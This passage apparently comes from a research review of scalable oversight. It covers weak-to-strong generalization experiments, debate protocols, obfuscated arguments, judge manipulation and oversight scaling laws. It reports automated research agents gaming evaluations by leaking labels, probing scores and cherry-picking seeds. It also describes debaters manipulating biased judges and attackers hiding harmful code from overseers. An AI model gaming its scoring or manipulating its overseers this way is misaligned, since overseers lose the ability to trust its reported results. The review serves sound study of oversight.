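One of the agents' methods, EM posterior, scored 0.78. It relies on the predictions the student makes before any training, and treats a label as suspect if it contradicts a confident prediction.

1. Ask the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. Record how strongly it favours one of them.
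2. For each pair of replies, note how confident the teacher is, how strongly and consistently the student leans one way, and whether the two agree.
3. Estimate how often the teacher is right on pairs of each kind. The method has no correct labels to check against, so it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label, using Bayes' theorem.
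5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its new predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

For example, the student might give reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right on 60% of pairs like this one, the probability that A is better becomes

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.4}{0.7\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.6}\approx 0.61$$

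The student now trains on a label that favours A, although its teacher chose B. If the teacher were right on 80% of such pairs, the probability of A would be 0.37 and the label would favour B.

### Can the 0.97 be trusted?

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they in effect tuned their methods on the test questions. One agent trained its model from many random seeds, kept the best-scoring one and used it to train the next generation. Suppose the gap between teacher and ceiling is 10 points, and scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 seeds will then score about 2.5 points above the average, which adds 0.25 to the PGR without any improvement in the method.

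Agents also found ways to avoid the problem. In mathematics, where the task was to say whether a solution was correct, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, they ran the programs to test them, or identified which model had written each one and how reliable that model was. They also changed single predictions and used the resulting scores to find the correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that used these hacks. The researchers hadn't predicted any of them, and found that only a very strict submission limit, such as ten over hundreds of hours, would suppress them.

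Other teams have seen the same behaviour. The Arcadia Impact post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an agent that decided its score was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. A commenter had told Claude that its real goal was to do well on a hidden test, but the last 13 of its 20 submissions were still the same algorithm with different seeds.

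The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and results on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop their methods are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Lucky seeds and leaked labels from the chat task can't explain a score of 0.94 on mathematics, so most of the improvement was probably real.

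The search still depended on correct answers, because the server needed them to calculate every PGR, and people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have them. The PGR of 0.97 shows that a good method existed for these models, but not that anyone could have recognised it without an answer key. The transfer test is closer to the real situation, and the choice of method mattered a great deal there, since the second-best method did worse on code than the teacher.

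### Half a point in production

The researchers then tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a helpfulness preference dataset. Their best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues blame step 1, where the untrained model gave the two replies nearly equal probabilities. If the student in the example gives A only a 52% chance, the final probability for A is 0.42, close to the 0.40 from the teacher's label alone, so the method hardly corrects anything.

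They suspect "an elicitation failure on our part rather than a fundamental limitation". They had made the model answer with a single letter, A or B. They name two alternatives they hadn't tried: letting the model reason before it chooses, or comparing how probable it finds the text of each reply.

By the earlier criteria this is a fair defence, because researchers can measure the proposed fault separately from the final result. Without any training, they could check whether either way of asking better predicts people's known preferences on a few hundred pairs. If one does, and the defence is right, EM posterior should produce a clear gain with it. If the opinions become much more accurate and the student still improves by only half a point, the way of asking wasn't the main problem.

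The trial also needs a positive control that trains Sonnet on correct labels, because the half-point gain is hard to interpret without knowing how much Sonnet would have gained from them. If it would have gained ten points, the PGR is only 0.05. If it would have gained one point, the PGR is 0.5, and the experiment may have been unable to detect even a perfect method.

Another explanation, which Anthropic also raises, is that the agents' methods exploit peculiarities of the models and data on which they were developed. The second-best method relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, and it failed on code, where those predictions were much worse. This failure fits both explanations, but testing EM posterior on Sonnet with a better question could help distinguish them. The method should work if the single-letter question was the problem, and keep failing if it depended on something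 particular to the Qwen models. Even then, a new search on the production data might find another method that works.

Anthropic's summary says the team tried its most effective method in production, but the full report says the method used was EM posterior, which scored well below the best one. Trying a stronger method is therefore another obvious remedy.

### When is a plateau a limit?

If the idea itself caused the shortfall, scores should level off however the student is trained. But scores can also level off because everyone is trying the same thing. In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents no separate starting points. The agents soon settled on similar ideas, such as training the student on its own labels, and scored just under 0.7, a little less than three times the human baseline. Without the other run, this might have looked like a limit that all nine agents had reached.

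The 0.47 on code isn't a plateau either, because the agents never searched for a method on code. The researchers had reserved code for testing transfer, since agents kept finding shortcuts there. The evidence for a plateau would be stronger if several teams tried different kinds of method on several pairs of models and all stopped well short of the ceiling.

Theory suggests two further checks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a bound in which the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's noise. Longer training wouldn't help at that point, but removing bad labels might. The analysis also finds that success requires enough pre-training, so a method that fails with one student may still work with one that has had more pre-training.

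The number of labels also affects whether the student outperforms its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study simple linear models in which teacher and student have the same capacity. The student does better than its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because too few provide too little information and too many let it learn the teacher's noise as well. They cite a large study of language models that found the same decline with too many labels. They also find that extra labels help under some conditions when the student has more capacity than its teacher. A researcher who sees no benefit with 20,000 labels should therefore try fewer, such as 5,000, before concluding that the idea has failed.

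### Copied mistakes

Copying a teacher's mistakes is a different problem from making new ones. Suppose the teacher with 60% accuracy labels 100 questions. The student agrees with 54 of the 60 right labels and corrects 14 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives the 68% from the first example. It has made six new mistakes and copied 26. Better training on the task might remove the six new mistakes, but the 26 copied ones show that the student has mostly learned to predict its teacher.

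Systematic mistakes are more of a concern than accidental ones, because the student can learn the rule that produces them. For example, a teacher might have learned that longer replies are better, which is often true. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses misleading cues of this kind in a regression model. With enough labels, the student always outperforms its teacher if the cue is equally misleading in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labels. If the cue is more misleading in one than in the other, the student can fail to outperform its teacher even with unlimited labels. The paper also offers a remedy that helps when this difference is large, so this failure is also a limit of plain training.

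A student can have a high PGR and still make a dangerous systematic mistake. Suppose a student always copies its teacher's error on one kind of question, which makes up 2% of the test, and matches its ceiling of 80% on everything else. Its accuracy is 78% and its PGR is 0.9. Researchers could check for such mistakes by training a teacher that always prefers the longer reply, then testing the student only on pairs in which the shorter reply is better. If students kept choosing the longer reply under every known method, including ones designed to remove such a bias, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit than an average PGR of 0.4.

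### What theory allows

Several results from 2025 relate the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises them as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon)$$

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that depends on the models and the training. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. If $\epsilon$ is larger than the misfit, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. Random disagreement with the teacher would not produce the guarantee, because it would raise $\epsilon$ as well as the misfit.

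Roughly speaking, the remainder vanishes when the student predicts what teachers of this kind would say on average. Averaging cancels one teacher's accidental errors but not the errors that all such teachers share, which is another reason to worry more about systematic mistakes.

The guarantee also has conditions that real models may not meet. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification if the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Neural networks usually don't satisfy this, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju also prove a version for averages of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

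*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways a student can outperform its teacher in simple models. The student may be better protected against overfitting. It may have constraints that suit the task better. Or it may learn the easy features from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its own pre-training.

In favourable conditions, the student can improve greatly on its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find cases in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, which matches a known lower bound. If the student's error were exactly the square and the ceiling model made no errors, a teacher with an error of 0.3 would produce a student with an error of 0.09, giving a PGR of 0.7. A teacher with an error of 0.1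 would give a PGR of 0.9. So a PGR below 1 can be the best possible result with a given teacher, and a better teacher would raise it. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can bring out a feature from pre-training, but that the student's error falls only to a level that depends partly on the teacher's errors.

### A proof against two methods

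*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proving a limit. It treats a pre-trained model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. The weak teacher's examples show which persona people want but also contain errors.

The paper proves that, in this setting, plain training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Label refinement, in which the strong model sees the teacher's examples and writes new labels, also leaves such an error, because the strong model has to guess which persona the examples represent. If it puts 10% of its weight on the wrong persona, about 10% of the new labels will come from that persona, and refining more labels in the same way doesn't change that share.

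But they also prove that a third procedure reaches the target. It separates the personas in the strong model's output, finds the one that best matches the teacher's examples, and learns from the strong model's own version of that persona. The teacher's examples therefore contain enough information to identify the right behaviour, and the two standard methods fail to use it.

The proof assumes that the personas are distinguishable and that the teacher's version of each persona is closer to that persona than to any other. The full procedure is impractical for real language tasks, but the researchers tried a simplified version on GPT-4o-mini. They sorted its answers into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak teacher's answers and trained the model on it. Plain weak training made the model less accurate. Refinement kept its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while the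 clustering method did both. A proof against the idea itself would have to rule out every possible procedure, for example by showing that two different intended behaviours can produce identical weak labels and that nothing in the strong model distinguishes them.

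## What would a failure of the idea itself look like?

Nobody has a proof of that kind against debate either. Researchers can instead look for a fault that remains when the players are as good as they can be, or for a benefit that shrinks as the players improve, because poor execution can't explain either result.

### Perfect players

Weak play cannot explain a poor result in the rebuilt picture game, because its players calculate the best move instead of guessing at it. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the judge could name 99% of handwritten digits from four well-chosen squares, compared with 61% from four random ones, so good players had plenty of room to help. Yet on all six sets of pictures, debate at full strength was at most 2.9 points better than pooling the judge's guesses over many random selections.

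Debate had no clear lead over consultancy, even with a trained judge, and weak debaters can't explain the result. This counts against debate only in a very simple game. How debate performs when the arguments are long is a harder question.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice has to argue that Bali is colder than Alaska. She points to a closed jar and claims that it holds an even number of beans, and that if it does, Bali is colder than Alaska. Together the two claims imply her conclusion, which is false, so one of them must be false. Bob can't tell which without counting the beans. If the number is even, the "if" claim is false. If it's odd, the claim about the beans is false, and the "if" claim counts as true because its condition isn't met.

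Alice can then split each claim in the same way, using a new jar each time. She now has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a single claim will almost certainly find it true.

A judge would reject an argument built on irrelevant claims, so a dishonest debater picks subclaims that sound relevant. Each should probably be true if her answer is right, and about as likely true as false if her answer is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too long to search and neither knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

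Barnes, Christiano and colleagues discovered how serious the problem was in debates between people. Their work began at OpenAI in 2019, and *Writeup* describes its aim as getting correct answers from experts when the evaluators aren't experts. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as a train on a circular track or a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew little physics.

The team spent much of its time fixing faults in the implementation. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. When debaters changed what their words meant partway through, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Online workers judged carelessly, so the team looked for people who were careful but still needed help, keeping only those who answered all five reasoning questions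 correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

None of these repairs eliminated obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. This is more informative than an ordinary null result because the team had already dealt with the obvious implementation problems. Their work demonstrates a way for debate to fail, but they don't report how often such arguments fooled judges. When asked whether other experts could find the flaws, one of the researchers said the team hadn't tested this systematically.

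Honest arguments don't look very different. The team had written out two of them less than halfway, and each already had around 30 steps. An error in any one of many steps could undermine the conclusion. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step. If errors in the steps are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 essential steps should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion ($0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$).

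### Why better debaters don't help

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. An honest debater who could reliably say which claim is false could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number, but the debate doesn't help him do that. In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob likewise had to know in every round which half was wrong.

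They don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments are more troubling. An experienced physicist may distrust an argument because problems of this sort usually get messy when approached that way. This suspicion is reasonable, but it comes from having solved many problems, and it is hard to justify step by step to a lay judge.

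A more skilled debater would find the flaws in many of today's obfuscated arguments. But in the basic game, the opponent is equally skilled and can choose subclaims that are hard for both debaters. Training improves both sides, so it moves the limit to harder questions without removing it.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate could settle any problem in PSPACE if the players had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano now think that if the debaters are limited, people can trust debate only on problems in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are questions whose full proof is short enough to write out and check, so the debaters could give the proof to a checker without debating at all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this restriction is severe because a model may reach an answer by a short computation even when the version a person can check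 is far too long to write out.

Strictly speaking, obfuscated arguments fall between an idea failure and an implementation failure, because debate would still work with the unlimited players its theory requires, but nobody can supply them. Researchers may have a better judge model next year, but they will never have unlimited computing power. For planning research, obfuscated arguments therefore count as a failure of the original idea on long, fragile arguments.

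### Doubting a lie instead of refuting it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Their game works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
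3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They break up that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.
5. In each round, Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses them if she didn't. Bob's score is the reverse.

Take Alice's four claims, exactly one of which is false. Bob says just that, which gives each claim a 75% chance of being true and her conclusion no chance at all. Alice picks one claim and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four the claim is true and she gains 0.25, and once in four it is false and she loses 0.75:

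$$0.75\times 0.25-0.25\times 0.75=0$$

A dishonest prover can gain only if she knows more than Bob, the estimator, about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator who can keep her average gain close to zero without using much more computing power than she does. The computing power he needs grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so each round must have few subclaims.

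The protocol protects the judge from false arguments, but it accepts true ones only under two conditions. The honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and the argument has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong})\le \rho\,\epsilon$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Here $\rho$ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In a chain of 30 essential steps, $\rho$ is 30. When every subclaim is essential, the protocol loses its advantage over checking the whole argument.

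Some true answers have only fragile arguments, and the protocol rejects these answers because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The theorem guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument only a small average reward, at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Training would have to pick out that small advantage from a lot of noise.

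This repair replaces the original idea with a more cautious one. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that people can trust a long argument only if random checks could find its flaws, for example because it would take many flaws to make the argument wrong. Stability is a mathematical statement of that limit. The new protocol still has this limit, but the dishonest side no longer benefits from it. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, but the new protocol only requires the honest side to doubt a lie by the right amount.

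The new version does well by the earlier standards for a fair defence. It identifies the fault, states what it gives up, and makes a prediction that could fail, since the prover's average reward should show whether training has worked. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 revision describes the protocol as mitigating the problem, although the title still uses the word "avoiding".

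The new idea's value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to find such arguments in empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support one conclusion. They also suggest that a programmer could supply enough tests to make it likely that the code is correct, even if Bob doubts each test. A long mathematical proof is less promising because one wrong step can invalidate it.

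### Did training refute the repair?

The theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find one. Guan and Hou attribute their null result to a mismatch between incentives and learning, and write that the failure was "not merely due to insufficient scale".

The prover defended an answer to a question about a QuALITY story, and a separate copy of the same model estimated the probabilities of its subclaims. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge at the end, with a majority vote over several checks. The main models had 1 billion parameters and trained for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator was correct about 60% of the time, with no upward trend. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

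Guan and Hou support their claim by listing the theory's assumptions and saying how each one broke down. Even the final verdicts, which the theory assumes are correct, were noisy. But this list supports the opposite conclusion, because if the theory's conditions didn't hold, it made no prediction that the experiment could contradict. Evidence for a mismatch would be a prover that still failed to learn when the estimates, subclaims and verdicts were all good.

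Guan and Hou's plan for future work would provide such a test. They would first make the final verdicts reliable, then collect coherent subclaims, then train the estimator by itself, and only then train both players together. After that they would test arguments with hidden flaws, which their study didn't include. They describe comparisons with direct answering and ordinary debate but report no accuracy for either, so nobody can tell whether the new protocol did worse than the old one.

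Two larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, didn't learn reliably either. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. All three models may have been too weak to play the game at all, in which case their failures wouldn't show that size doesn't matter.

### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

The theory allows for a judge with little time or computing power, but not for one whose mistakes a debater can predict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can exploit such mistakes in people by having language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style. It repeated an early framing, spoke at greater length, slipped in logical fallacies or used professional-sounding jargon. This side accused the real culprit in some debates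 and an innocent suspect in others.

Each of 369 people judged one debate, and 297 of them read a manipulated one. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models and had pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure only the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a language model. Such rhetoric is a reasonable stand-in for a trained debater's, since a trained debater would also keep what works. Honest debaters can use the same tricks, so the effect doesn't inherently favour lies. But if only the dishonest side uses them, a judge who would otherwise be right 60% of the time is right about 51%.

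Recognising the manipulation may have protected judges. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find bias more readily in a side they have already rejected. Only 30% of judges correctly named the manipulated side, so a warning would have to work much better than judges' own suspicion.

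Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this an effect of speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two. The gap could therefore be due to the second two mysteries being harder.

This violates a premise of the idea, though the problem may be fixable. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Researchers could test whether a checklist might help by directing judges to such evidence. If trained judges with a checklist and a warning still moved by 8 or 9 points, it would be much harder to blame the implementation.

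Predictable mistakes do more damage in a long debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that the outcome depends on how well the judge handles the worst claim a debater can steer towards, not the average one. Suppose a judge gets 5% of simple claims wrong. If nobody can predict which ones, the judge gets 5% of debates wrong this way. But if a dishonest debater can predict them and choose among 20 lines of argument that each end in a different claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one ends in a claim the judge gets wrong ($1-0.95^{20}$). With 100 lines, the chance is over 99%. These figures are too pessimistic because the honest debater can try to steer elsewhere, but the danger still grows with the debaters' skill.

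Voudouris and colleagues suggest varied juries as a remedy. If seven judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 3% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly AI judges' errors correlate on one test, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, under the statistical model used in that paper, the majority of seven would still be wrong about 19% of the time.

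Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent, at least when every judge had the same prompt. Carro and colleagues did find that discussion helped varied panels of seven but not uniform ones. But voting can't remove an error that most of the jury shares, and a debater in training would look for exactly those errors.

### Which way does the benefit slope?

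A single null result fits every explanation in this section, but the explanations disagree about what happens as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured such trends in four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They gave each model a score for each role, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with score $E_G$ beats an opponent with score $E_H$ with probability

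$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. They then compared these scores with a measure of each model's general capability. They expected a floor where models are too weak to play, then a rising line, then a plateau where extra capability no longer helps.

In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no harder to judge as debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, capability made little difference in either role. In the game about hiding harmful code, greater capability helped the attacker a lot and the overseer almost not at all. The researchers also estimated the chance of success when trusted models oversee stronger ones in a series of steps. For a total gap of 400 points in general capability, they estimated 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three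 games.

The debate result, which Engels and colleagues call promising, is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Better judges would also answer more of these questions correctly without a debate. The debaters' line is flat partly because when both debaters improve, one gets better at defending the truth and the other at attacking it. Nobody had trained these debaters against the judge, so the result can't show whether they would learn to exploit the judge's errors.

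A more useful trend is how the gain over direct answering changes. Researchers would first improve both debaters while keeping the judge the same, then improve the judge while keeping the debaters the same.

| Explanation for a null result | Gain as debaters improve | Gain as the judge improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The debaters were too weak | Rises | Changes little |
| The judge was too weak | Changes little | Rises, then falls once the judge needs no help |
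| Debaters can exploit the judge's errors | Falls | Rises only if the better judge lacks those errors |
| False arguments have flaws nobody can find | Rises on short arguments, levels off or falls on long ones | Changes little |
| Debate doesn't help | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |

Only the first two rows support the reply that the models weren't good enough. A falling gain in the middle column would be the worst result for debate, because its supporters expect it to work for supervising ever more capable models. A flat line is ambiguous unless the models have passed the earlier checks. For example, Guan and Hou's three models could all be on the floor that Engels and colleagues describe, where the line is flat whether or not the idea is sound.

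Changing only the debaters also has a statistical advantage. The judge's score without a debate stays the same, so an error in measuring it can't create a slope. With four debaters at evenly spaced levels of capability and 300 independent judgments for each, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise or fall of about 11 points between the weakest and the strongest. With 3,000 judgments each, which is affordable with model judges, it could detect about 3.4 points. Results are harder to interpret when both players change. Even with 12 pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the other model.

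To distinguish obfuscated arguments from ordinary weakness in the debaters, researchers would also have to vary argument length. The dishonest debater could defend the same false answers with arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, built so that she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If stronger honest debaters found the flaw at every length, Barnes and Christiano's worry would apply mainly to weak debaters. If each new generation of honest debaters did better at 10 steps but no better than chance at 1,000, more training would be unlikely to fix the original game.
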